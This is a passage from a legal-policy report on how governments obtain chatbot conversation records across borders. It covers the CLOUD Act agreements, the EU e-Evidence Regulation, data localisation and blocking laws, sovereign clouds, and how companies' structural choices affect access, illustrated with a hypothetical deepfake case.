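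The US government must assess whether a partner's law protects privacy and civil liberties before it can conclude an agreement, according to *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Congress reviews the agreement before it takes effect, and the Justice Department must reassess it every five years. Each order must concern serious crime and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. In Lawfare, Propp (2022) adds that orders under the British agreement must rest on articulable and credible facts. This standard is likely easier to meet than probable cause, which foreign police must show when they request contents under a treaty.

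The UK may not target American citizens or permanent residents, or anyone in the United States. If British police accidentally collect information about Americans, they must limit how they keep and share it. The United States can block orders that threaten free speech, and the UK can refuse when American prosecutors might seek the death penalty.

None of this would protect the user in Toronto, who is neither American nor in the United States. If the woman in the picture had lived in Leeds instead of Lyon, British police could have sent an order for the chat directly to the company in California. The British offence would have needed to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, the agreement's threshold for serious crime.

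### How Britain has used its agreement

The British agreement came into force in October 2022. Over the next two years the UK made 20,104 requests under it, or about 27 a day, according to US Justice Department figures that Deedman and Propp cite. Fewer than 1% sought evidence for use in court. Nearly all the others relied on British interception warrants, which cover both stored and live messages. Prosecutors can almost never use material obtained under these warrants at a British trial, so the agreement has helped detect crimes much more than prove them. To get evidence for a trial, police need an overseas production order under a separate 2019 law, which took some time to come into use. The UK expects the number of these orders to increase significantly and perhaps exceed the number of warrants.

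The United States has used the agreement much less, as one would expect when American companies hold so much of the world's data. The Justice Department has also complained that data protection law makes some British providers reluctant to comply. Some providers say privately that they would prefer a British law forcing them to answer, because nobody could accuse them of handing over customers' data voluntarily. Australia signed its own agreement in 2021, and it took effect in 2024.

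The worst dispute has been about encryption. In June 2025, members of Congress from both parties objected to a secret British notice that allegedly required Apple to be able to produce readable data. Under the CLOUD Act, an agreement may not create a duty to decrypt. The Justice Department replied that any such duty came from British law, not the agreement. That answer is legally sound, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks the United States should not reward a country that makes such demands.

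### Talks with Canada and the EU

Canada was already negotiating an agreement with the United States in 2022, and the talks were still under way in June 2025. An agreement could allow the California provider in the invented case to give Toronto police the conversation without breaking American law.

The EU began its talks in 2019, but they soon stopped while EU institutions argued over their own law on electronic evidence. They resumed in March 2023. The Atlantic Council's *Sovereignty without borders*, a paper that Microsoft supported, draws on workshops held in May and June 2026 with officials, academics and company staff. Participants described the talks as well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025, but frozen by the time of the workshops.

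The reasons they gave have little to do with criminal evidence. American demands for control of Greenland had damaged trust early in the year. Europeans also resented American support for far-right parties and attempts to portray EU online safety laws as censorship. A US Supreme Court ruling had also made it easier for the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, and the EU's main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States relies on that agency's independence. A late-June meeting of EU and American ministers disappeared from the public calendar without explanation.

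Workshop participants thought the main obstacle was probably a lack of American interest. They spoke anonymously, so it is hard to judge how much each one knew. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) still described the agreement as under negotiation in June. The talks may have stalled without either side ending them.

### How a European order works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), or e-Evidence Regulation, lets authorities in one member state order a company in another to produce or preserve electronic evidence "regardless of the location of the data". The United States needed an act of Congress to establish the same rule after the Microsoft case. Denmark is the only member state not bound by the regulation.

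Orders can be sent to any company, European or not, that offers services in the EU and has a substantial connection there, such as an office, a significant number of users or advertising aimed at a member state. A companion directive requires the company to name an office or a legal representative in the EU to receive orders. The member state where that office or representative is located is responsible for enforcing them, and the company can largely choose which state that is.

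| What the authorities want | Who can approve the order | For which crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Production of a user's name, contact and payment details, or of internet addresses needed only to identify the user | A judge or prosecutor | Any |
| Production of other logs or of contents | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some cybercrime, child abuse, payment fraud and terrorism offences |
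| Preservation of any of this data | A judge or prosecutor | Any |

The provider's record that a request went to Norway would count as traffic data, since the regulation's definition includes the route of an interaction. Prosecutors would need a judge's approval to get it, as they would for the chat itself. They would also need a judge's approval to get the safety flag, whether a court regards it as a log or as content.

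An order covers only what the company has stored when the order arrives, so it cannot make the company record a suspect's future chats. The regulation creates no general duty to keep logs. If a provider deletes chats after 30 days, an order on day 31 will probably produce nothing unless a backup survives. The regulation also does not require companies to decrypt anything.

#### Deadlines and checks

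The company normally has 10 days to hand over the data, but only eight hours when someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger, including from an attack on critical infrastructure. But a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the regulation, limits orders to a specific crime that has already taken place. Police could therefore use the eight-hour deadline to find a kidnapped child, but not to check on a chatbot user who might be planning an attack, unless the planning is itself a crime.

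When a judge orders a company to produce logs or contents, the issuing authority usually has to notify the enforcing state at the same time. That state has 10 days to object, and the company must wait until the state clears the order or the 10 days run out. In an emergency, the company hands over the data without waiting for the state's response. The state can still object within 96 hours of the notification, and if it does, the investigators may have to delete the data or restrict its use.

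The enforcing state can refuse if the order would breach legal privilege or rules protecting press freedom, or if the suspect has already been tried for the same crime. It can also refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, unless the offence is on a list of serious offences. It can object more broadly on fundamental rights grounds only in exceptional cases, when the breach would be "manifest".

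No notification is necessary if the investigators reasonably believe that the crime took place in their own state and that the person whose data they want lives there. This exception is sensible for a French case whose only foreign link is an Irish office, but it also removes an important check. The company receives only a certificate, which leaves out the summary of the case and the reasons why the order is necessary and proportionate. Without notification, nobody outside the issuing state sees those reasons before the company hands over the data.

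People whose data the authorities obtain can challenge the order in the issuing state, which is usually where the trial takes place. This should avoid the problem EncroChat defendants faced when trial courts refused to examine how France had collected the evidence. Suspects and their lawyers may also try to persuade the authorities to issue an order, which is more than most American defendants can do to get records from abroad.

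A company that defies an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. Salgado and colleagues note that its legal representative is jointly liable, and so has a strong reason to insist on real access to the company's data.

### Whether a chatbot provider is covered

The regulation applies to a "service provider" and does not mention chatbots. A company is covered only if it fits at least one part of the definition of that term.

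The first category is electronic communications services, which include email, messaging and internet calls. EU telecoms law defines them as services that allow an exchange between people. A user who types to a chatbot is communicating with a computer, so an ordinary chatbot does not seem to qualify. Pell and Salgado read the American Stored Communications Act as wider on this point.

The definition also covers companies that assign domain names and internet addresses, which is irrelevant to a chatbot. Its last category is online services that let users communicate with each other. A recital excludes services whose users can communicate only with the provider, which describes a basic chatbot fairly well. The exclusion no longer fits if the product offers group chats or is part of a social network. Grok's replies on X, for example, are posts on a service that lets users communicate with each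 other.

The remaining category, the most promising for prosecutors, covers online services that "make it possible to store or otherwise process data" on behalf of users. The recital defines processing as creating or altering data with computing power, which describes inference almost exactly. But the article also requires storage to be "a defining component of the service", so running a model for users is not enough to place a company in this category.

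A consumer chatbot usually saves past conversations, uploaded files and finished pictures so that the user can return to them. Many people rely on this storage, and it would be strange to call it incidental when the app's home screen is a list of old chats. But people mainly use a chatbot to get answers, and it would still work if it deleted everything at the end of each session. The recital equates "defining" with "essential", which supports the company's argument that it is not covered. On balance, a chatbot with a permanent history probably qualifies and one that keeps nothing after answering probably does not, so the same company could be covered for its consumer app but not for a zero-retention API.

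Official guidance has not resolved this. The Government of Ireland's *FAQs* give online marketplaces, cloud hosting, social media and gaming platforms as examples of services that may be covered, but not chatbots. They advise each company to make its own assessment and refer it to *Service providers under key legal frameworks on e-evidence* (2025), a guideline from Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors. As Salgado and colleagues point out, nobody notifies a company in advance that it is covered, so it may first find out when an order arrives.

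According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU has also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. This does not decide whether ChatGPT is a service provider under the rules on criminal evidence. If anything, the comparison slightly weakens the prosecutors' case, because storage is not an essential part of a search engine.

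There is little doubt about the largest companies' connection with the EU. *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules* (Kroet, 2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 120 million monthly users in Europe by October 2025. A small American chatbot with an English-only website and a few European visitors might fall outside the regulation, since a website being available in the EU is not enough on its own.

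Prosecutors who are unsure whether the rules cover the chatbot company could consider sending the order to its cloud host, because the recital mentions cloud hosting. They must normally send the order to the company that decides how the data is used. They may go to the host instead if they cannot identify that company or if approaching it could harm the investigation. Even then, the host may have only encrypted files.

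### When American law forbids the disclosure

A California provider may receive a European order for a chat that American law forbids it to disclose. Under the regulation, the company must then send a reasoned objection within 10 days, and it cannot object merely because the data is stored in the United States. If the issuing authority wants to uphold the order, it must ask a court in its own state to review it. The company preserves the data in the meantime but does not have to hand it over.

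The court first decides whether the foreign law applies and forbids disclosure. If it does, the court weighs the interests on both sides. It must give particular weight to what the foreign law protects and to how closely the crime is connected with each country, including where the victim and the user live. It also considers the company's links with the foreign country, the seriousness of the crime and the penalties the company could face.

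A French court weighing an American law against the needs of a French investigation might lean toward enforcing the order. Participants in the Atlantic Council workshop called the procedure "more bark than bite" and expected its first uses to be unpredictable. They made much the same criticism of the American balancing test. If the court upholds the order, the company has to choose between a European fine and a possible breach of American law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Digital Evidence in Europe* urges both sides to restart talks on an agreement. An agreement would be a much better solution because it could remove the American ban for orders that qualify.

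The status of chatbots under these laws is uncertain. The EU definition requires storage to be essential and the American one does not, so a chatbot that keeps little could be subject to the American ban but not to European orders. If American courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots at all, the conflict would largely disappear, and a company could comply with a European order for a chat more easily than with one for an email.

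### An uneven start

Member states had until 18 February 2026 to pass the laws under which companies name their representatives. Most missed the deadline, and in March the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 of them. Ireland was the most important, since most of the big foreign technology companies have their European offices there. It passed its law on 15 July, a month before authorities could start sending orders.

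The technology is also late in some places. According to De Clercq's *The EU e-Evidence package*, a Dutch law firm's guide, the Dutch system for exchanging orders should be fully working in the first quarter of 2027, with requests going through the older channels until then. Many police officers are not ready either. In a survey for Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), 8% of officers were very familiar with the new rules and 40% were not familiar with them at all.

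The first annual statistics on European orders should appear in 2027. Until then, the best guide to likely demand is the number of requests EU authorities already send to companies. Eurojust's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* counts 303,289 in 2024, up from 87,015 in 2018. The count covers eight companies, including Google, Meta and TikTok, but none whose main business is a chatbot. About 76% of the 2024 requests succeeded. Many sought only account details, which companies could already disclose voluntarily, so the new orders should make more difference when authorities seek contents.

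### Two wider treaties

The Council of Europe has added a similar but weaker system to the Budapest Convention. Under Article 7 of its Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, authorities in one country can order a provider in another to disclose subscriber information, such as a name or billing address. If the provider does not answer within 30 days, they can ask its government to enforce the order. Article 8 also lets them ask the provider's government to compel disclosure of traffic data. To obtain content, authorities must still use mutual legal assistance, although the protocol provides a faster procedure for emergencies.

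The protocol needed five ratifications to enter into force. Serbia and Japan were the first to ratify it, in 2023, and in July 2026 Europol and Eurojust expected it to enter into force in August. It applies only between countries that have ratified it. A country that ratifies it can still opt out of Article 7 or require notice of every order sent to companies on its territory.

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that a name can be the most sensitive fact in a case, for example when police want to identify an anonymous critic of the government. A company may also lack the staff or incentive to notice that an order is abusive. Supporters reply that subscriber data generally reveals less than messages do, and that the protocol includes data protection rules. Countries can also require a prosecutor or judge to supervise orders. Several of these safeguards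 are optional, so users' protection depends on what their provider's country has chosen.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime has a much wider potential membership and is more controversial. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states, not including the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. The UN's convention against organised crime had the same threshold and took almost three years to reach it.

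The UN treaty does not let police send orders for chats directly to foreign companies. It requires each member to be able to order subscriber information from providers that offer services on its territory, much as the Budapest Convention does. Otherwise it relies on requests between governments. They can ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime has nothing to do with computers.

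Human rights critics object mainly to that breadth. Some governments impose sentences of four years or more for criticising officials or for same-sex relationships, and they could use the treaty to seek evidence in such cases. Critics also complain that the treaty's safeguards depend heavily on each country's own law. Defenders point to Article 6, which bars interpreting the treaty as permission to suppress human rights. They also point out that a country may refuse a request that aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or sex. A country may also refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law.

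These provisions should work when a repressive government asks a country with independent courts for evidence. They do little when two repressive governments cooperate willingly, although such governments can already cooperate without a treaty. Ratification by other countries would change little for American chatbots, because the ban in the Stored Communications Act would still apply.

### A French order served in Dublin

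Suppose the California provider has appointed a legal representative in Dublin. As in the treaty example, the user has posted the picture online, and the prosecutor has about three weeks before the provider erases the deleted chat from its main database.

The prosecutor should first send a preservation order to Dublin. The order does not require a judge or a minimum sentence, and it lasts 60 days, with a possible extension of 30. If France formally requests the data within that time and tells the company, the company must keep the data until the request is answered. The request can go through a treaty, so a quick order to Dublin could protect the chat during a ten-month wait for a reply from Washington.

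Next, the prosecutor can order the company to identify the account that made the picture. The order would need enough detail for the company to find the account, such as a copy of the image file. Within 10 days, France should have a name and login addresses that point to Toronto.

France can get the chat only if a judge approves and the crime is serious enough. French law normally punishes sharing a sexual deepfake with up to two years in prison, but the maximum rises to three years, the regulation's threshold, if the offender publishes it online. The public post therefore qualifies. If the user had sent the picture privately to one friend, France could have used a European order to learn the user's name but not to read the chat.

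The judge must notify Ireland because the user does not live in France. The notice goes to the Director of Criminal Justice International Cooperation, a post that the new Irish law created. Ireland would have little reason to object, because since 2021 it has punished sharing intimate images without consent, including images that only purport to show the person. The order would cover the chat in Ireland, the backup in Germany and the safety flag in Virginia. This is a clear improvement for France, whose prosecutors could use a European Investigation Order to get the German copy but not the chat in Ireland, because Ireland does not take part in that system.

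A company that wanted to resist could deny that storage is a defining component of its chatbot. It could also argue that the order does not cover this chat because the user was in Canada. Article 2 limits orders to data from services offered in the EU, and this chatbot is available in France, but a recital refers more narrowly to "services offered to the user in the Union". If a court followed that wording, France could get a chat typed in Lyon but not one typed in Toronto about a woman in Lyon. France has the better argument, since the article does not mention the user's location and a recital cannot override it.

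The company's strongest argument would be that American law forbids it to disclose the chat. A French court could reply that neither the user nor the victim is American and that French law treats the crime as committed in France. The main American link is the company itself. The court might well uphold the order, but the company could appeal against any Irish fine, and the dispute might take longer than a treaty request. The prosecutor would therefore be wise to send a treaty request to Washington when sending the order to Dublin.

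## Laws that keep data in a country or forbid its disclosure abroad

A blocking law forbids giving data to foreign authorities except through approved channels. The American ban that could stop the California provider from answering a French order works like one. China has a stricter ban and the EU a looser one, and some states also require companies to keep data within their borders. People often call all these rules "localisation", but they affect criminal investigations in quite different ways.

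### Four things called localisation

| Rule | What it does | Example | Effect on a foreign order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data localisation | Requires a company to store data, or a copy of it, in the country | Russia's personal data law | None, if the company can still open the data from abroad |
| Transfer limit | Lets data leave only on certain conditions | The EU's privacy law | May forbid a subsidiary to send data to its foreign parent |
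| Blocking law | Forbids disclosure to foreign authorities without a treaty or official approval | China's Data Security Law | The company may have to break one country's law |
| Data residency | Commits a company, by contract, to store or process data in a chosen place | OpenAI's regional storage for business customers | None, because a contract cannot override a court order |

The provider in the hypothetical case stores its chats in Ireland, though no law required it to. "Data sovereignty" is a separate concept, which CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* describes as protecting Europe's most sensitive data from outside interference and foreign laws. A data centre in Dublin run by engineers in California keeps data local but does not give it that protection.

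### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not require anyone to keep personal data in Europe. It lets data leave if the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately, or if the sender provides safeguards such as standard contract terms. A few narrow exceptions allow transfers without either. The Commission has made a finding of adequacy that covers American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

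EU Regulation 2018/1807 bars a member state from requiring companies to keep non-personal data on its territory, unless the requirement is proportionate and justified by public security. A company also cannot refuse an authority's lawful demand for data on the ground that the data is in another member state. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the ban on national localisation rules into the Data Act.

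Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign judgment or official decision that requires a company to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article leaves other grounds for transfer available, so it is not the flat ban on disclosure that many people take it to be. *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, expl, that the company needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a ground for sending it abroad. The foreign order by itself provides neither. Where a treaty exists, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to it.

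Article 32 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is a similar rule for non-personal data held by cloud services. If no treaty covers the order, and obeying it could break European law, the company may comply only on three conditions:

- The foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and to give reasons, including why it is proportionate.
- A foreign court can review the company's objection.
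- That court can take into account the interests that European law protects.

An American warrant might well meet the conditions for disclosure, because it has to describe what investigators want and a judge can hear the company's objections and weigh foreign law. A company that is unsure can ask a national authority for an opinion, and may refuse the order if it receives no reply within a month. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *International governmental access to data* offers providers help in obtaining an opinion.

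A chat linked to an account is personal data, so Article 32 would not cover the deepfake request. The article could cover the capacity records that might help prove the inference took place in Norway, if a cloud service held them in the EU.

### The EU's plan for sovereign clouds

The European Commission wants public bodies to rely less on foreign cloud companies, and in June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) says three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and that foreign laws on access to data may conflict with European rights. The proposal would sort cloud services into four levels (Inside Global Tech, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth*, 2026).

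| Level | Main requirements | Can a US-controlled company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU as well, and measures to prevent foreign access to customer data | Yes, if the measures are good enough |
| 3 | European ownership and control | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as meeting certain conditions |
| 4 | European control of the software too | No |

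Nearly all cloud services sold to public bodies would have to meet level 1. Governments would assess which sensitive uses need a higher level. The Commission could later require companies in some sectors to make similar assessments, but the proposal would not require consumer chatbot providers to store chats in Europe.

Critics disagree about whether the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is too strict or too weak. Eurosmart's *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act CADA* (2026), from a European digital security industry group, calls for removing exceptions that would let customer data leave the EU at levels 2 and 3. On the day the proposal appeared, the technology trade association CCIA called it discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development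 Act Proposal*, think the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service (EPRS), still listed it as legislation in progress. CADA's upper levels also depend partly on a security certificate for cloud services that the EU has long planned but not adopted.

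### China and Russia

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, applies the same rule to personal information. If disclosure without approval has serious consequences, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan under the Data Security Law and may lose its licence.

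These bans restrict a company much more than Article 48 does, because a European company can look for another legal ground for disclosure, while a company holding data in China has to wait for the government's approval. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, stated in its 2025 privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. If someone in Lyon had used its chatbot to plan a fraud, French police would probably have had to ask the Chinese authorities for the chat.

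If a data centre in China only ran the inference and stored nothing, the two articles would have little to apply to. If the service kept prompts where it processed them, as AWS does for some models, the ban would cover the chats for as long as they stayed there. A Chinese company that kept its logs in Singapore to avoid the two articles would still face a 2018 law that forbids people and organisations in China from assisting foreign criminal investigations without approval.

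Russia's localisation law covers any service, including a chatbot, that collects personal data from people in Russia. Since July 2025 it has barred companies from using databases abroad when they collect Russian citizens' data, though they may send a copy abroad afterwards if they follow separate transfer rules. Russia blocked the networking site LinkedIn in 2016 for breaking an earlier version of the law. A chatbot company that complied would have a database within reach of Russian authorities, but an American court could still order it to produce a copy it controlled elsewhere.

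### When an American warrant meets Article 48

Suppose the user in Toronto posts the deepfake through an American service, and prosecutors in California obtain a warrant for the chat and serve it on the provider's head office. A wholly owned Irish subsidiary manages the storage in Ireland, and the provider's lawyers argue that Article 48 forbids disclosure.

Guidance from the European Data Protection Board undermines that argument. The Board says that Article 48 does not apply when an authority serves an order on a parent company in its own country and the parent then asks its European subsidiary for the data. But sending the data to the parent is still a transfer and must pass both of the GDPR's tests. If prosecutors had served the Irish subsidiary directly, Article 48 would have applied, so they have a good reason to serve the parent instead.

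If the California company ran the Irish storage itself, there might be no transfer between companies. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes final guidelines on cross border transfer of personal data* explains that a transfer needs a sender and a separate recipient. Giving the chat to American prosecutors could still count as a transfer if the GDPR applied to the company's handling of that chat.

#### What the company can do

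The company should first preserve the chat, since the user has deleted it and the 30-day cleanup is approaching. It can give prosecutors the safety flag from Virginia without involving Ireland, and ask them to request the chat from Ireland under the US-Ireland treaty. In the Microsoft case, Ireland told the American courts that it would consider such a request as quickly as possible.

If the prosecutors insist on the warrant, the subsidiary needs both a ground for the transfer and a legal basis for the disclosure under the GDPR. The transfer may be easy to justify, because the parent may belong to the Data Privacy Framework. A legal basis for the disclosure is harder to find. The EDPB considers consent usually inappropriate and rules out reliance on the user's contract. It accepts that disclosure may sometimes protect someone's vital interests, as when a child has been abducted. A company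 can rely on its own legitimate interests only in exceptional circumstances, and the regulators have previously concluded that a user's rights outweighed a company's wish to avoid foreign penalties.

The European Commission took a less strict position in its 2017 brief to the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case. It agreed that a foreign order does not by itself make a transfer lawful and called treaties the preferred route, but it suggested that the GDPR's exceptions, such as the one for important public interests, might permit some disclosures. Regulators interpret those exceptions strictly, so a company that relied on the Commission's reading would run some risk of a fine, which can reach 4% of worldwide turnover for a breach of the transfer rules. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for sending European users' data to the United States. That case concerned continuous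 transfers of a whole service's data, however, and no European regulator is known to have fined a company for answering a single American criminal warrant.

#### How an American judge would weigh it

The company can ask the American court to cancel or narrow the warrant. Neither Ireland nor the EU has an agreement under the CLOUD Act, so the company cannot use the Act's special procedure and has to rely on comity. Judges usually consider how important and specific the request is, where the information originated and whether investigators could get it another way. They also compare the two countries' interests, and many consider how much hardship the company would actually face.

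Foreign blocking laws have a poor record of preventing court-ordered disclosure. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held, in a civil case, that a French blocking law did not remove American courts' power to order disclosure. The law dates from 1968 and carries up to six months in prison. OVHcloud's French parent also invoked it in Canada. The only well-known conviction under the law, upheld in 2007, resulted in a fine of 10,000 euros. This limited enforcement gives judges some reason to doubt that a company faces a serious risk of punishment.

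In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks. The banks had withheld records sought in an investigation into North Korea's evasion of sanctions, arguing that Chinese law required prosecutors to request them through a treaty. The judges accepted that the laws conflicted, but gave more weight to American national security and doubted that a treaty request to China would work.

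The deepfake provider would have a better case than those banks did, because Ireland is a more reliable treaty partner, the chat began in Toronto, and neither the user nor the victim is American. But neither of them lives in Ireland, and the warrant asks for one conversation that is central to the crime. An American judge would probably still order the provider to produce the chat. The provider could then comply and disclose as little as possible, or refuse and appeal a contempt finding, as Microsoft did.

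### Whether a sovereign cloud keeps American authorities out

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee, under oath, that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's agreement. He replied that he could not, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft examines each American demand and contests those it considers unfounded. A colleague described the company's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe.

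The answer followed directly from the CLOUD Act's control test, though French critics treated it as a damaging admission. Six days later, Microsoft announced more protection for European customers, including European staff to supervise remote access to its systems and, more usefully, encryption keys that customers could hold themselves.

#### A German company with an American owner

Amazon has tried to solve the problem partly through company structure. Its AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. A German company runs it, though Amazon still owns that company. The managers are EU citizens, and the systems can keep working if the connection to the rest of AWS fails.

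Under German law, the owner of a limited company can normally give its managers binding instructions, which suggests that Amazon has control in the American sense. But managers do not have to follow unlawful instructions, and they could argue that the GDPR forbids the disclosure and that Amazon therefore has no legal right to the data. An American court might reject this argument if it asked only whether Amazon could get the data in practice. No published ruling has addressed this structure.

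AWS responds to such doubts by saying that the design of its servers prevents its own staff from reading customers' data while programs run. It also reports that since 2020, when it began publishing the figure, no demand has led it to give the US government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. This record is reassuring for those customers, but it does not cover ordinary consumers, and a company's past success in resisting orders does not limit what a court may demand.

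#### European owners using American software

Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's software from its own data centres in France. Microsoft supplies the technology but does not own Bleu or run the service. An order to Microsoft should therefore obtain much less data than it would from Microsoft's own cloud, for the same reason that a data trust worked better than a subsidiary.

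European ownership does not fully protect data from foreign disclosure orders. A European company that does enough business in the United States might itself receive an American order, as OVHcloud received a Canadian one.

An AI service adds another company that may be able to read the data. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector. It was to run on the cloud of an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft technology. American prosecutors could try to serve OpenAI instead of the host, so the protection depends on whether OpenAI can retrieve the chats. If the California provider in the invented case rented storage from a sovereign cloud but kept its own access, a warrant served in California would work as before.

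### Does localisation help?

Data localisation laws help police most when they would otherwise have to wait a long time for a foreign government's help. If Canada required chatbot companies to keep Canadian users' chats in Canada, police in Toronto would have a local data centre to search and perhaps local staff to question. India's central bank used this reasoning in 2018, when it ordered payment companies to store payment data only in India so that it would have "unfettered supervisory access". In 2021 it barred Mastercard from signing up new customers in India because the company had broken the rule, and it lifted the ban a year later, after Mastercard complied.

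India's localisation rule worked because Mastercard wanted to stay in the Indian market, which gave the central bank power over the company as well as the data. A state with that much power over a chatbot company could often use a production order instead of a localisation rule and let the company choose its data centres. Even when data is stored locally, a search without the company's cooperation may yield only encrypted disks.

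Localisation can also protect people from foreign orders, but only with a further barrier such as a blocking law, local ownership or encryption keys that nobody abroad can use. Many services in China are locally owned and covered by a blocking law, and China's rules probably keep a good deal of evidence from foreign police. This protects users from abusive foreign requests, but also fraudsters with victims abroad.

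#### Cost and security

A company that must run AI inference in one country cannot send work to idle chips elsewhere. Anthropic's 10% surcharge for keeping inference in the United States gives a rough idea of what this restriction costs in a country with plenty of data centres. Customers in a small country would probably pay more, if the service could be hosted there at all. A law can require local inference even where there isn't enough electricity to run it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty from the practical ability to run AI systems, which also requires electricity, cooling and network connections.

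Supporters of localisation argue that it makes data safer. Eurosmart, for example, presents it as protection against unlawful access and service interruptions. *Europe's Cloud Security Regime Should Focus on Technology, Not Nationality* (2023), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that shutting out leading American cloud companies and restricting data flows weakens security. Both groups have ties to companies that stand to gain from the policies they favour.

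The war in Ukraine shows why a country may need copies of its data abroad. Until February 2022, Ukrainian law kept government data out of foreign public clouds. Parliament relaxed the rule about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and ministries began copying their records abroad. Microsoft, which helped with the move, later reported that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a government data centre. A law requiring every copy to stay in the country would have made the loss of that data centre far more serious. A law that requires one copy at home but allows backups abroad avoids most of this danger.

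#### Easier surveillance at home

A local-storage law that helps police investigate crimes also helps a government that wants to read its critics' messages. After China required local storage, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-owned company's data centres in 2018 and kept the encryption keys in China. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple had never given Chinese authorities the contents of a Chinese user's iCloud account before the cybersecurity law took effect in June 2017, but did so in nine cases over the next three years. The cases were few, and Apple did not disclose how many accounts they covered, but after the change Apple could no longer respond that American law forbade the disclosure.

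The danger may be greater with chatbots, because people tell them things they would not put in an email. The danger also depends heavily on the country. In Canada, police would still need a judge's approval to read the Toronto chat if the law required it to be stored there. In Russia, where courts offer little protection against the security services, the location of the database could matter a great deal to a user who had asked a chatbot about organising a protest.

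## How companies can choose the states that reach their evidence

Where no localisation law applies, a company decides where to keep its data. It also decides who holds the decryption keys, how long to keep records and which of its subsidiaries deals with the user. These decisions can affect which states are able to obtain the records. Companies usually make them for reasons unrelated to government access, but a few have said they wanted to limit what governments could obtain.

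### What each choice changes

Most of these choices affect a state's power to enforce its laws. Canada's right to try the user does not depend on how the company organises itself, because the user typed the request in Toronto. The place of incorporation matters more when the company is the suspect, because its home state can then claim jurisdiction based on the company's nationality.

| Choice | What it can change | What it leaves intact |
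|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Which state can try the company as its own national, and whose courts can most easily order it to produce data | Orders from states where it has offices or enough customers |
| Contracting company | Which company in the group is responsible for the user's data, and often which privacy law applies | Orders to a parent that can retrieve the data |
| Data-centre site | Which police can enter the building, and which blocking law applies | Orders based on control of the data |
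| Who holds the keys | Whether the company can produce readable content | Access to account records and searches of the user's devices |
| Retention period | Whether anything is left to produce | A preservation order that arrives in time |
| EU state of the representative | Which state enforces European orders and may object to them | The power of other member states to issue those orders |

The choice of contracting company can matter less than it seems. ChatGPT users in France have a contract with an Irish subsidiary of OpenAI, while users in Toronto have one with an American company. The Irish company is responsible for the French users' data under European privacy law, but an American court could still order its parent to produce any chat the parent can access.

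The messaging service Telegram combined several of these choices to resist court orders. It has long told users in its FAQ that different legal entities in different countries control its data centres, and that it splits the decryption keys and stores them away from the data. It claims that a government would therefore need court orders from several countries to get any data.

Most companies choose locations for more ordinary reasons. Norway attracts data centres with cheap hydropower and a cool climate. Low corporate tax drew American technology companies to Ireland long before police sought chatbot records. Some business customers insist on European storage, and servers closer to users respond slightly faster. One way to test a company's motive is to ask whether the move changes who can open the records. If engineers at headquarters keep full access, the company probably moved for a reason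 unrelated to evidence or misjudged the law.

### Proton and the Swiss surveillance rules

Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched an AI chatbot called Lumo in July 2025. Six months earlier, the Swiss government had proposed new surveillance duties for online communication services. Services with more than about 5,000 users would have to identify those users and keep each user's last internet address. The largest services would also have to store metadata (such as who sent a message and when) and answer some police requests automatically. The Record reported that Jean-Louis Biberstein, an official leading the work, called the rules necessary to fight cyberattacks, organised crime and terrorism, and promised strict safeguards against mass surveillance.

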